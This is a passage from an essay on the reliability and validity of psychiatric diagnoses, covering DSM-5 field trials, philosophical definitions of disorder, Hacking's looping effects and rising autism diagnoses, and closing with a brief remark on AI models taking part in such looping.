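Structured interviews leave clinicians little room to differ. To see how DSM-5 would do in ordinary practice, the American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Of the 2,246 patients who took part, over 86% had two interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart. The researchers picked the two clinicians at random. Neither had met the patient before or knew what the other had decided, and both interviewed in their usual way before filling in a computerised checklist. The researchers included patients who had several disorders or unclear symptoms. They also sampled more people with rare diagnoses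 and weighted the results to allow for this.

Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported the results, which included these:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, sites combined | Lowest and highest site | The trials' own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 and 0.72 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | Very good |
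| ADHD | 0.61 | 0.45 and 0.71 | Very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | Good |
| Major depression in adults | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only | Questionable |

The labels are generous. Before the results came out, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) pointed out in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* that psychiatric researchers had traditionally counted any kappa below 0.4 as poor. Spitzer had led the work on DSM-III, whose trial reached an overall kappa of 0.66 in the comparable group of patients. In defence of the later trials, Regier and colleagues note that many diagnoses in the DSM-III trial had fewer than six patients, and that nobody calculated a margin of error.

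Clinicians often disagreed about who had depression, even though its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV. Regier and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between disorders. One clinician may diagnose a traumatised veteran with PTSD, depression, anxiety and a drinking problem, while another diagnoses only PTSD because it seems to explain all the symptoms. They then agree about PTSD but not about the other diagnoses. Depression also takes many forms. The criteria require at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations. Two patients can both qualify while sharing only one symptom.

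Kappa also helps show how likely a second clinician is to agree with a diagnosis. If a proportion P of a clinic's patients have a diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician will confirm it is κ + P(1 − κ), and the chance that the second will give it to someone the first did not is P(1 − κ). At the Houston site, kappa for depression was 0.25 and 36% of patients had the diagnosis, so a second clinician had a 52% chance of confirming it and a 27% chance of making it when the first had not. For PTSD at the same site, the chances were 82% and 13%. It may therefore be certain that a doctor diagnosed a patient with depression but only about 50% likely that another doctor would agree.

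Disagreement about who has depression does not show that nobody has it, because clinicians may disagree mostly about borderline cases. Clinicians can also agree on a diagnosis that does not pick out a distinct condition. Regier and colleagues use the example of fever, which doctors can identify reliably although it has many causes.

### Whether the label marks a distinct condition

The DSM's approach to this question goes back to *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970), which proposed five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis: a clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of patients' families. When Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good outlook from those with a poor one. They concluded that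 "good prognosis" schizophrenia was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, thought Robins and Guze's method assumed that disorders are separate things. Robins and Guze took the fact that a disorder runs in families as strong evidence that it is a "valid entity", but height also runs in families and doesn't divide people into separate types.

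Kendell and Jablensky wanted to see a gap between people with a disorder and people without it. Suppose we plotted everyone in a city by the number and severity of their depressive symptoms. If depression is a separate condition, there should be many well people, many depressed people, and few in between. They called the thinly populated region a zone of rarity. It doesn't have to be empty. For example, some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but they are too uncommon to cast doubt on the category.

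A diagnosis could also qualify as valid if it is defined by something more basic than symptoms, such as the gene for Huntington's disease, that clearly distinguishes it from similar conditions. The ultimate cause can still be unknown. Pathologists could recognise the spongy brain tissue of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease before anyone had thought of the abnormal proteins that cause it.

By this standard, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not been shown to be valid. Most attempts to find gaps between related disorders, or between depression and normality, had failed. Small changes in the definition of depression greatly changed how many people had it, which we would not expect if the definition followed a natural boundary. The genes that raise the risk of generalised anxiety looked much the same as those for major depression. But Kendell and Jablensky stressed that researchers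 had seldom done the right kind of study, so the diagnoses had not been refuted either.

Researchers have done many more such studies since. In 2020, Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 317 findings from statistical tests of whether psychological characteristics vary by degree or mark separate groups. Findings that favoured degree outnumbered the others five to one. Autism was among the six characteristics that looked most likely to mark separate groups. This is some evidence that autism is more likely than most diagnoses to be a distinct condition, but it does not show where the boundary lies or that everyone with the diagnosis falls inside it.

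Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, describes several looser accounts of kinds that philosophers have designed with biological species in mind. For Richard Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism causes them to. A psychiatric condition could meet this description without having a single cause or a sharp boundary.

### What a useful diagnosis tells you

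Kendell and Jablensky wanted psychiatrists to keep their diagnoses. They said that a diagnosis has utility if it provides nontrivial information about a patient's outlook or likely response to treatment, or testable claims about what accompanies the condition. By that test, they considered many diagnoses "invaluable".

In their scheme, a category is either valid or not, while its utility is a matter of degree and depends on who uses it and for what. The concept of schizophrenia may be very useful to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. The best definition also depends on the purpose. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicted outcomes well, largely because it required patients to have been ill for some time. A much broader definition was better at identifying something highly heritable.

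Other psychiatrists have used "valid" to mean roughly what Kendell and Jablensky mean by useful. Spitzer wrote of "clinical utility (validity)" and counted a diagnosis as valid to the extent that it gives information beyond its definition. The claim "ADHD is a valid diagnosis" is well supported in Spitzer's sense, because the diagnosis gives information about heredity, school problems and response to medication, but it is unproven in the stricter sense. *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* describes a similar shift between "validated", meaning that evidence supports a category, and "valid", meaning that the category is true or real.

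A diagnosis's usefulness for treatment is also weak evidence about what causes the disorder. The textbook chapter *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) uses the term *ex juvantibus* reasoning for the mistake of inferring a disorder's cause from what relieves it. People often make this mistake about ADHD when they assume that a child who settles down on a stimulant must have had something wrong that the drug corrected. In 1978, Judith Rapoport and colleagues gave a single dose of amphetamine to 14 boys without an ADHD diagnosis, and these boys also became less restless and did better on tests of attention.

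### Alternatives to the DSM's categories

If most disorders are matters of degree, one response is to measure the degree. In 2017 Roman Kotov and colleagues published the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. It is based on factor analysis, the method behind the general factor of intelligence, and groups symptoms by how often they occur together. Narrow groups of symptoms combine into syndromes, and syndromes into broad spectra. Depression and generalised anxiety are close together in the "distress" part of the internalizing spectrum, which may help explain why the field-trial clinicians had trouble with both. A set of scores would replace the statement "she has major depression". As in the old dispute about intelligence, a broad dimension may cause the symptoms under it or only summarise them. Even with scores, a doctor still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to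 prescribe something.

The US National Institute of Mental Health began its Research Domain Criteria project because it doubted that the DSM's categories were the right basis for studying biological causes. Researchers using this framework choose a function, such as responding to a threat or a reward, and study it at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour, in people with any diagnosis or none. The project is a plan for research and provides no diagnoses, so it has no bearing on whether a given patient is depressed.

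Denny Borsboom, whose causal account of test validity appeared in the last section, questions whether anything underlies the symptoms. In the network theory he developed with colleagues, symptoms cause one another. A man sleeps badly, so he is tired, so he makes mistakes at work, so he lies awake worrying. If the links are strong enough, the loop can continue after whatever started it has passed. "He can't sleep because he is depressed" would be misleading, since the sleeplessness is part of what his depression consists of. Such a loop would be the sort of mechanism that Boyd's account of kinds requires. But many network studies collect data from each person only once, so they can't show that the bad sleep came before the worry.

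The psychologist Peter Zachar suggests that we stop expecting to find one correct list of psychiatric categories in nature. He calls these categories practical kinds, meaning patterns that are stable enough to be worth naming and that people choose among according to their purposes. Some categories are still better than others, since only some predict relapse. But whether depression is one condition or several may have no answer until someone specifies what the answer is for.

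The American Psychiatric Association is planning a manual that borrows from several of these ideas. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises five papers that the association's committee published in January 2026. A full assessment would cover the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological markers, a diagnosis that can be more or less specific, and symptoms that cut across diagnoses. The committee proposed the name *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, and by May Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) had reported that the manual would take it. According to WBHM (2026), a public radio station, the next version will be an online "living document" with no strict timeline. After that change, a claim that something is not a DSM diagnosis will have to specify a date as well as an edition.

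Critics doubt that the plan deals with the manual's main problem. An overview in Psychiatric Times (2026) lists genetic risk scores and brain-imaging subtypes of depression among the candidate biological signals. A later commentary, Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), argues that the committee largely overlooks whether the diagnoses are valid. Sears (2026), in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?*, reports on an editorial arguing that more categories and biological markers will not help, and that psychiatry should start from people's experience, relationships and social context. The committee's plan also includes social context, so the disagreement on that point is about what should come first.

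### What the word "disorder" adds

DSM-5 defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. "Significant" and "dysfunction" both seem to require a judgment about how people ought to be. Biomarkers could one day show that ADHD is a single condition with a sharp boundary, but that would not establish that it is a disorder, just as a positive pregnancy test does not establish that pregnancy is a disorder.

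The philosopher Anna Alexandrova coined the term "mixed claim" for hypotheses about causes and statistical relations such as "Stimulants reduce impairment in children with ADHD". She does not think scientists should eliminate such claims, because "impairment" without the value judgment would no longer be what parents and doctors want to know about. She asks researchers to state the value judgment openly, check whether the result would hold under a different one, and consult the people it affects.

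A mixed claim can be uncontested. Almost everybody agrees that being too depressed to eat is bad, so "severe depression impairs people" can be as well established as any finding in medicine. In milder cases, whether a person counts as impaired depends on the threshold someone chooses.

Christopher Boorse tried to define disease without relying on values. In his account, a part of the body or mind functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction about as well as is typical for the person's species, sex and age, and it is diseased if it functions far below that level. A heart that pumps weakly is diseased whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether to treat it is a separate question that does depend on values. If he is right, "ADHD is a disorder" is an ordinary factual claim that biologists could check.

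To make the comparison, somebody has to decide how far below typical is too far. Elselijn Kingma also asked why we should compare people with others of the same age and sex. If we compared people with Down's syndrome only with one another, most of them would count as functioning normally. We reject that comparison because we already think Down's syndrome is a medical condition, and Kingma argued that Boorse has no value-free way to justify the choice.

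Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, which combines a factual claim with a value judgment. Some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. A man who can't read because he never went to school has a problem but no dysfunction. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that a disease made slaves run away. Slaveholders considered running away very harmful, but on Wakefield's account Cartwright was wrong, because no mechanism in the people who fled had failed.

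Wakefield's definition is the most plausible of these, but it is hard to apply. To know whether an inattentive child has a dysfunction, we would have to know what human attention evolved to do, and no one observed its evolution. Attention may also work as it always has and cause trouble only because children now spend six hours a day at desks. Reading raises a different problem, because people invented writing too recently to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Wakefield can reply that reading depends on older mechanisms that fail in some people, though it is often unclear which mechanisms those are.

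Neurodiversity advocates accept that autistic people and people with ADHD differ from others, but deny that the difference is a defect. They argue that much of the harm comes from surroundings that suit other kinds of minds. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, described failures of understanding between autistic and non-autistic people as a "double empathy problem", because each side misreads the other. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the detail as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more. In 2025 her group repeated the experiment with 311 people and found no difference between the types of chain. The newer result counts against a general autistic deficit in passing on information, but also against the idea that mixing the two groups causes the loss.

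The usual objection to the neurodiversity view is that some autistic people never learn to speak, injure themselves and need care all their lives, and no change to a classroom would prevent this. An advocate can answer that they need help whether or not their condition is called a disorder, just as pregnant women need care although pregnancy isn't a disorder. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that "disorder" is the wrong word for the severe cases. People who argue about whether autism is a disorder often have different autistic people in mind. Under Wakefield's definition, autism could be a disorder in some people and not in others, because one person with the diagnosis could have both the dysfunction and the harm while another has neither.

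### Whether homosexuality was ever a disorder

DSM-II, published in 1968, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove it. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and in 1974 about 58% of those who voted supported the trustees. People who distrust psychiatry often cite the vote as proof that diagnoses are only opinions.

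"Homosexuality is listed in the DSM as a disorder" was true in 1970 and false in 1975, because the vote changed the listing as a parliament changes a law. The vote could not settle the separate question of whether homosexuality *was* a disorder in 1970, just as the astronomers' vote could not alter Pluto.

Part of the question was factual. Psychiatrists had long believed that gay people were disturbed, mainly because the gay people they studied were psychiatric patients or prisoners. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them in therapy. She gave them personality tests and asked experts to judge the results without knowing which men were gay. The experts rated the two groups as similarly well adjusted and could not pick out the gay men. So the claim that gay men were disturbed as a group was already false when textbooks made it in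 the years before 1973, and psychiatrists could have suspected this from how they found their subjects.

The trustees also relied on a definition of mental disorder from Spitzer, who drafted their case. He proposed that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or regularly goes with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people had neither, so by his definition the old classification had always been wrong. His definition fits the rest of medicine fairly well, and the earlier editions had offered no better one, even if a critic could say that he chose it to get the result he wanted.

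The other definitions are less comfortable because homosexuality could qualify as a disorder under them. Boorse accepted that it might count as a disease in his sense if it came from a mechanism that failed to promote reproduction, but insisted that this would be no reason to disapprove of it or treat it. Wakefield requires both dysfunction and harm. No one has established a dysfunction, but he judges harm by the standards of the surrounding culture, and many Americans in 1960 thought that being gay was a terrible misfortune. If someone did discover a dysfunction, his account would seem to imply that homosexuality was a disorder then and is not one now, although nothing about gay people had changed. He could answer that the harm came from how others treated them, and that harm of this kind should not count. His definition would then depend on a moral judgment about which harms a society is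 entitled to blame on the person.

The old classification is straightforwardly true only on the view that something becomes a disease when a profession or society labels it as one. Kendell and Jablensky list this view among the concepts of disease that philosophers have catalogued. A good reason to reject it is that psychiatrists could then never be mistaken about what is a disorder, and Hooker's study would have been irrelevant.

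### What happened to Asperger's

The removal of Asperger's disorder in 2013 was a different kind of change, although people describe both as removals from the DSM. The association decided that the distinction between people with this diagnosis and other autistic people was not worth keeping, without deciding that they had no disorder.

The evidence against separating Asperger's from other types of autism was about reliability. In 2012 Catherine Lord and colleagues reported on 2,102 young people whom specialists at 12 university centres had assessed with the same instruments. The distribution of scores was similar across centres, but the centres differed greatly in how often they diagnosed Asperger's rather than another type of autism, so a child's diagnosis could depend on where he was assessed. In the DSM-5 trials, by contrast, clinicians agreed fairly well about the merged category, with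 a kappa of 0.69.

For people who already had an Asperger's diagnosis, mostly just the name changed, since DSM-5 told clinicians to count them as autistic. The change could matter more to new patients. Regier and colleagues compared the share of patients who had any of the old autism diagnoses with the share who met the new criteria. It rose from 23% to 24% at one site and fell from 26% to 19% at the other. The fall was largely because some patients there now fitted a new diagnosis, social communication disorder, for people who have trouble with conversation but don't have the fixed interests or repetitive movements of autism.

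"Asperger's doesn't exist any more" is true if it means that DSM-5 has no such diagnosis, but false if it means that the people diagnosed with it have recovered or were never autistic. The World Health Organization's classification kept Asperger's syndrome until a new edition took effect in 2022, so before then even the first reading was true only of the DSM. "My brother has Asperger's" can still be true if it means that he fits the description in DSM-IV. If the speaker means that her brother has something other than autism, Lord's results are evidence against her claim, because experts using the same instruments could not agree on who belonged in which category.

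## Categories that change the people they describe

By the time DSM-5 dropped Asperger's disorder, some people with the diagnosis had been calling themselves "Aspies" for more than a decade. They had joined groups, read one another's memoirs and used the diagnosis to explain themselves to employers. Ian Hacking argued that classifying people changes them, sometimes so much that experts have to revise the classification, which then changes people again. He called this the looping effect. Classificatory feedback is the weaker idea that classifying people changes them, whether or not anyone has to revise the classification afterwards.

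### How multiple personality spread

Hacking's main example was multiple personality disorder, a diagnosis for people who seem to have several separate personalities that take turns in control. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), around 1970 there were so few cases in the history of Western medicine that one could list them by name. In 1973 a best-selling book, *Sybil*, described a woman with 16 personalities. According to The New York Review of Books, women wrote to thank its author for helping them understand that they were "multiples" too, and psychiatrists soon began finding cases among their own patients. The diagnosis entered the DSM in 1980. *Tossed in an acronym salad*, a review of Hacking's book in Times Higher Education, puts the number of American cases at 6,000 by 1986.

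In a 2006 essay for the London Review of Books, Hacking divided the story of multiple personality into five elements: the classification, the people who receive it, the experts, the institutions they work in, and the knowledge, meaning whatever the experts teach as fact, true or not. Each acted on the others. Experts gave the diagnosis to unhappy people seeking help. An international society gave the experts standing, and weekend courses trained more therapists to recognise the condition. The experts taught that sexual abuse in childhood caused it and that patients had repressed the memory. Talk shows broadcast this, so a new patient could arrive already knowing what multiples were like. In therapy, patients recovered memories of abuse. They also produced more alters, because drawing out alters had become part of the treatment. Experts then added these symptoms to their description of the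 disorder, and later patients learned from the new description.

According to Hacking, the average number of personalities per patient rose from two or three to 17 within a decade. *Multiple personality disorder* (1989), an analysis of 236 cases from 203 clinicians, gives an average of 15.7. But the figure varied with the clinician. In 1988 Philip Coons and colleagues reported an average of 6.3 in a smaller group of patients. Some doctors refused to look for alternate personalities. Hacking describes a patient in Ontario who told her doctor that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked to see her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and said, "This is the person I am treating, nobody else." Hacking thought that a patient who accepted this would probably become a very different person from one whose therapist believed in the diagnosis.

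Psychiatrists still disagree about how much of the condition therapists created. Meganck (2017), in *Beyond the Impasse*, compares the two main theories. According to the trauma theory, children split off parts of themselves to cope with abuse. Its main support is that most patients report abuse. In the 1989 analysis, 79% reported sexual abuse. But most of this evidence comes from what patients recall years later, and clinicians have seen few children with alters. According to the rival theory, patients learn the role from therapists and the media, mostly without pretending. This would explain why the diagnosis is so much more common in some countries and periods, why it is unevenly spread among clinicians, and why alters multiply during treatment. The theories can be combined, since abuse might make someone more open to suggestion. New cases may not settle the question. *The Manufacture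 of Personalities* argues that the condition has had so much publicity that no one can be sure a new case arose without suggestion.

In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association renamed multiple personality disorder dissociative identity disorder (DID). Therapists stopped expecting patients to have fully distinct personalities and, according to Hacking, patients stopped presenting them. He called the condition a transient mental illness, meaning one that exists only at a certain time and place. That label may have been premature, since *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* cites DSM-5's estimate that 1.5% of American adults have the disorder in a given year.

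### What was true in 1955

Hacking separates two claims about this history. One is "There were no multiple personalities in 1955; there were many in 1985." The other is that in 1955 being a multiple personality was "not a way to be a person". Nobody experienced themselves as a multiple or dealt with friends, family and employers as one, but by 1985 people did.

Whether it is true that there were multiple personalities in 1985 but none in 1955 depends on what a multiple personality is. Believers in the disorder think the claim is false because people had alters in 1955 but nobody diagnosed them. Sceptics also think it is false, because they believe there were no real multiples in 1985 either. Hacking accepted the claim. Even as a count of diagnoses, "none" is slightly wrong, because in 1954 two American psychiatrists published the case later known as *The Three Faces of Eve*. Refuting the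 believers would require evidence that people in 1955 who had never heard of alters did not have them, and few records from the time could provide it.

The claim about ways to be a person concerns how people lived, so a historian can check it against letters, clinic files and television schedules. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for multiples as there were gay bars, but five years later he went to one. Believers and sceptics can both accept the claim about ways to be a person, because it leaves open what caused the symptoms. But it is vague. Eve's doctors treated her as a multiple before 1955, and Hacking doesn't say how many people must live in a certain way before it counts as a way to be a person.

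The claim "high-functioning autism is a recent invention" is false about the traits but true about the identity. Hacking, who used that term, thought it absurd to say that nobody had high-functioning autism in 1950, since people with those traits certainly existed. But nobody then lived as a high-functioning autistic person. In his reconstruction, some children first had to be diagnosed with autism and grow up to speak and socialise fairly well before adults who had never been diagnosed could recognise themselves in them.

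### Whether feedback makes categories unstable

Hacking drew a general conclusion from his cases, that kinds of people are "moving targets". Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs the argument in four steps:

1. People are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the people they classify.
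3. Experts must then revise the classifications to keep up with the changes.
4. So the categories of the human sciences are inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that they lead to the third. A classification needs revising only if many of the people under it change in similar ways and the change affects the criteria or the stereotype. People diagnosed with HIV may feel frightened or face stigma, but this doesn't alter what HIV is or how doctors test for it. Some classifications do loop, and Tsou counts multiple personality among them. But if step 3 is true only of some classifications, the conclusion is also true only of some.

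A large international study of depression found a common core of symptoms, including sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. But Western patients more often express depression as guilt, and Chinese patients as headaches, dizziness and other bodily complaints. Tsou suggests that looping can create local subtypes like these while the core stays the same.

His psychiatric examples are less secure than his example of HIV. He lists schizophrenia among the classifications that do not loop, because he thinks it picks out a biological kind. Hacking told a different history, summarised in Laimann's *Capricious Kinds* (2018). Psychiatrists at first treated hearing voices as a minor symptom of schizophrenia, so patients reported it freely. About thirty years later it seemed universal among them, and psychiatrists made it a major criterion. When patients began trying to avoid the diagnosis,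 they stopped mentioning voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight. Both accounts could be right if the criteria changed while the illness stayed the same. This assumes a single underlying illness, which researchers have established for HIV but not for schizophrenia.

Other critics deny that looping is unique to people. Rachel Cooper uses the example of marijuana. Once governments classified the plant as an illegal drug, growers moved it indoors and bred much stronger strains. Tsou adds that some botanists now divide it into several species. *Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi 2009) uses the example of dogs. People picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them, and over thousands of years this produced animals so different that they needed new names, from "dog" to "golden retriever". Hacking replied that microbes and horses don't know how we classify them. But some of his own examples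 are small children and severely autistic people, who may not know either, and who change because their families and schools treat them differently. Cooper also asks why a change that works through awareness should matter more than one that works through antibiotics, which affect only bacteria.

Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, has a good answer to Cooper's question. People can be wrong about which category they belong to, and they can pretend to belong to one. A student who wants extra time in exams can exaggerate the symptoms of ADHD, but a wolf can't pretend to be tame to get the benefits of being classified that way. Classifying people also makes new actions possible. Cooper doubts this, and imagines a cave dweller who bangs flints together to make music before anyone has language. Allen replies that the cave dweller must still be able to tell making music from making fire, which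 is a kind of classification. In the same way, nobody could come out as autistic before the category of autism existed.

### Feedback that hides itself

Hacking and his critics mostly argued about instability. Laimann thinks feedback can do more damage to knowledge when it keeps a category stable. Suppose a society believes that women are naturally unsuited to engineering. Schools steer girls away from it, employers turn women down, and few women become engineers. Researchers then find that women seldom choose engineering and take this as confirmation of the belief. Researchers can tell that something is wrong when people stop fitting a description, but they get no such warning when the description helps to make people fit it.

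Laimann explains this by distinguishing the features that define a category from the social position that comes with it. A person is unemployed if they are available for work but don't have any, but unemployed people also face stigma. Researchers trying to explain why unemployed people have worse health tended to look at lack of money and loss of routine. O'Donnell and colleagues found in 2015 that stigma harms their health too, and that few earlier studies had considered it. If researchers overlook the social position, they may attribute its effects to the defining features.

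On this view, the speed of change matters less than whether researchers understand its causes. Bacteria mutate quickly, but biologists can study them in the laboratory and know how mutation works. The social meaning of a category is harder to study because it differs between groups and can shift for reasons no one can test, as the meaning of "homosexual" did after the Stonewall riots of 1969. The philosopher Tuomas Vesterinen is more hopeful. He thinks knowing how the feedback works can improve an explanation by showing where it applies. For example, if Western patients hear the kinds of voices their doctors expect, a psychiatrist who knows this will not assume that patients elsewhere hear the same things.

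The best defence of Hacking draws on his lecture *Kinds of People* (2006). By then he had given up the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class, and he insisted that every case is different. He allowed that a rare set of genetic anomalies might cause most autism, and that this would be a fixed target for research. But he said that the anomaly "is not autism", and that the disability had changed over sixty years, including its boundaries and what it was like to live with. Tsou's example of HIV fits this well, since the virus can stay the same while life with the diagnosis changes. However, Hacking still said in the same lecture that kinds of people are moving targets, without limiting this to some of them, so the defence supports a narrower claim than the one he made. On the narrower claim, researchers have to find out case by case which parts of a category change.

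### Claims that expire or make themselves true

Claims about people with a diagnosis, like claims about race, often need a date and a place. "Depressed people feel guilty" fits depressed people in London better than those in Beijing. "Patients with multiple personality have about 16 alters" was roughly true of the cases in the 1989 analysis, but would have been badly wrong twenty years earlier.

Generalisations can also become false over time. In 2000 the American Heritage Dictionary defined autism as "usually associated with intellectual impairment", as Hacking noted in the London Review of Books. In American data for 2022, only about 40% of the autistic children with IQ scores on record had an intellectual disability. Without a date, the dictionary's generalisation is now false, though it might still be true of the 1980s. If a model's training text spans several decades, it will include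 both the older and newer claims, often without dates.

A statement can even change the facts it reports. Suppose that 30% of people with some diagnosis avoid parties, and that each percentage point they hear quoted adds half a point to the true figure. If experts announce that a% of them avoid parties, the share who do so becomes

30 + 0.5a.

Announcing the correct figure, 30%, raises the share to 45%, so the announcement is out of date once people have heard it. Announcing 60% raises the share to 60%. That figure was false when the experts announced it, but anyone who checks afterwards will find it correct. Such a check can't distinguish a good forecast from a statement that caused what it predicted. To do that, researchers would need to compare people who heard the statement with people who did not.

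### Has autism become more common?

According to Hacking, the first attempt to count autistic children, in London, found 4.5 per 10,000. Since 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has regularly estimated the share of eight-year-olds with autism in a set of American communities.

| Year of the data | Autistic eight-year-olds per 1,000 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.7 | 150 |
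| 2006 | 9.0 | 110 |
| 2010 | 14.7 | 68 |
| 2014 | 16.8 | 59 |
| 2018 | 23.0 | 44 |
| 2022 | 32.2 | 31 |

The claim that autism has become more common is true if it means that professionals identify more children as autistic. The rate in the CDC's 2022 data, published in 2025, is almost five times the rate for 2000. CDC staff read medical and school records rather than examining the children. Starting with the 2018 data, they have counted a child only if the records contain an autism diagnosis, a matching billing code or a place in special education for autism. Changes in who gets assessed therefore change the rate.

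The pattern of the increase suggests that autism rates depend heavily on how children are assessed. In 2022 the rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 at a site in California, and it is hard to think of a biological cause that would vary so much between the two sites. White children had higher rates than Black and Hispanic children in the early reports but lower rates by 2022, as we would expect if Black and Hispanic children had been underdiagnosed. Michelle Hughes and colleagues divided the CDC's cases by severity. Between 2000 and 2016, the rate of profound autism, in which children have little or no speech or an IQ below 50, rose from 2.7 to 4.6 per 1,000. The rate of all other autism rose from 3.9 to 14.3, which accounts for about 85% of the total increase.

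Several teams have estimated how much of the rise in autism diagnoses comes from changes in diagnosis or recording. In Denmark, psychiatrists adopted new criteria in 1994, and the national register began to include outpatients in 1995. Stefan Hansen and colleagues used records of 677,915 children to estimate that these two changes explained 60% of the increase there, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 87%. Marissa King and Peter Bearman attributed about a quarter of the growth in California's autism cases between 1992 and 2005 to children who had previously had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. These figures don't necessarily apply to the United States after 2005. The unexplained remainder also includes the effects of greater awareness and easier access to assessment, so it doesn't measure how much autism itself has increased.

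A more direct method is to ask parents the same questions about children born in different years, as Sebastian Lundström and colleagues did in Sweden for nearly 20,000 twins born between 1993 and 2002. The share of twins with marked autistic traits stayed about the same, while autism diagnoses in the national register rose steadily. This is good evidence that the rise in Swedish diagnoses over those years did not come from a rise in the traits. It doesn't rule out a modest real increase elsewhere or since then, for instance because parents are older and more babies survive very premature birth.

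The claim that "autism has become more common" is true of diagnoses and, in Hacking's sense, of people who live as autistic, but it is unproven if it means that more children are born with the traits. Feedback may explain some of the increase. US law has listed autism as a special education category since 1990, which gives parents a reason to seek the diagnosis. As more people with milder traits are diagnosed, the public picture of autism changes, and more people recognise themselves or their children in it. The DSM's criteria have also changed, but for several reasons, so it would take a detailed history to show that this feedback forced the revisions.

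### Wider concepts and greater awareness

If a word's meaning widens, the number of cases it covers can rise without any other change in the world. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and mental disorder, had widened in this way, which he called concept creep. Concepts can spread outwards to new kinds of case, as "bullying" spread from playgrounds to offices, and downwards to milder cases, such as a single cruel remark where researchers had once required a repeated pattern. The claim that bullying has increased might then be true in today's sense of the word but false in its 1990 sense.

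Haslam's later research only partly supports the idea. He and Fabian Fabiano combined studies that had applied successive editions of the DSM to the same people. They found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses had become easier to meet. Another team that included Haslam examined the words that appear near "anxiety" and "depression" in text written since 1970. These words became more severe, whereas they should have become milder if the two concepts had spread to milder cases. The team suggested that people increasingly talk about both feelings as illnesses, which is a change in how people understand ordinary distress, but not quite the one Haslam had predicted.

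In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that mental health campaigns may raise the number of people who report problems. It suggests that campaigns help some people recognise real disorders, as intended, but may also lead people with mild distress to see it as a disorder, which may make the distress worse. For example, a teenager who decides that her nerves before a party are an anxiety disorder may stay at home and then find the next party harder.

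Experimental evidence supports the first step of this process. Dasha Sandra and colleagues randomly assigned young adults without ADHD to different workshops. Those who learned about ADHD were about twice as likely as a control group to think they had it, though their symptoms had not increased. Evidence that distress itself gets worse is more mixed. In an Australian trial of about a thousand teenagers by Lauren Harvey and colleagues, those who took a course in managing emotions reported slightly more anxiety and depression afterwards than those who did not. But that course taught skills rather than raising awareness. Aliza Werner-Seidler and colleagues found small improvements on average across 118 trials of school programmes to prevent depression or anxiety.

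Awareness can't explain the whole increase, because suicides, which don't depend on how people describe their feelings, also rose. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, the suicide rate went from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 10.7 in 2018. Hospital figures are less reliable evidence of a real rise. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that much of the increase in young people's suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey followed changes in screening and in how hospitals coded injuries. An awareness campaign could also increase reports of distress and still do good, if enough of the extra people who come forward need help. To find out, researchers would have to compare places with and without a campaign, follow people for years, and measure both how well they function and which labels they use.

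### AI models in the loop

A person who asks an AI model whether he has ADHD may get a description of the condition, a list of symptoms and advice on what to do next. In Hacking's scheme, the model is doing part of the experts' work and spreading their knowledge. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that large language models participate directly in looping, as both classifier and classified. Beyer focuses mainly on new categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists, and bases the argument on how the models behave, not on whether they are conscious.

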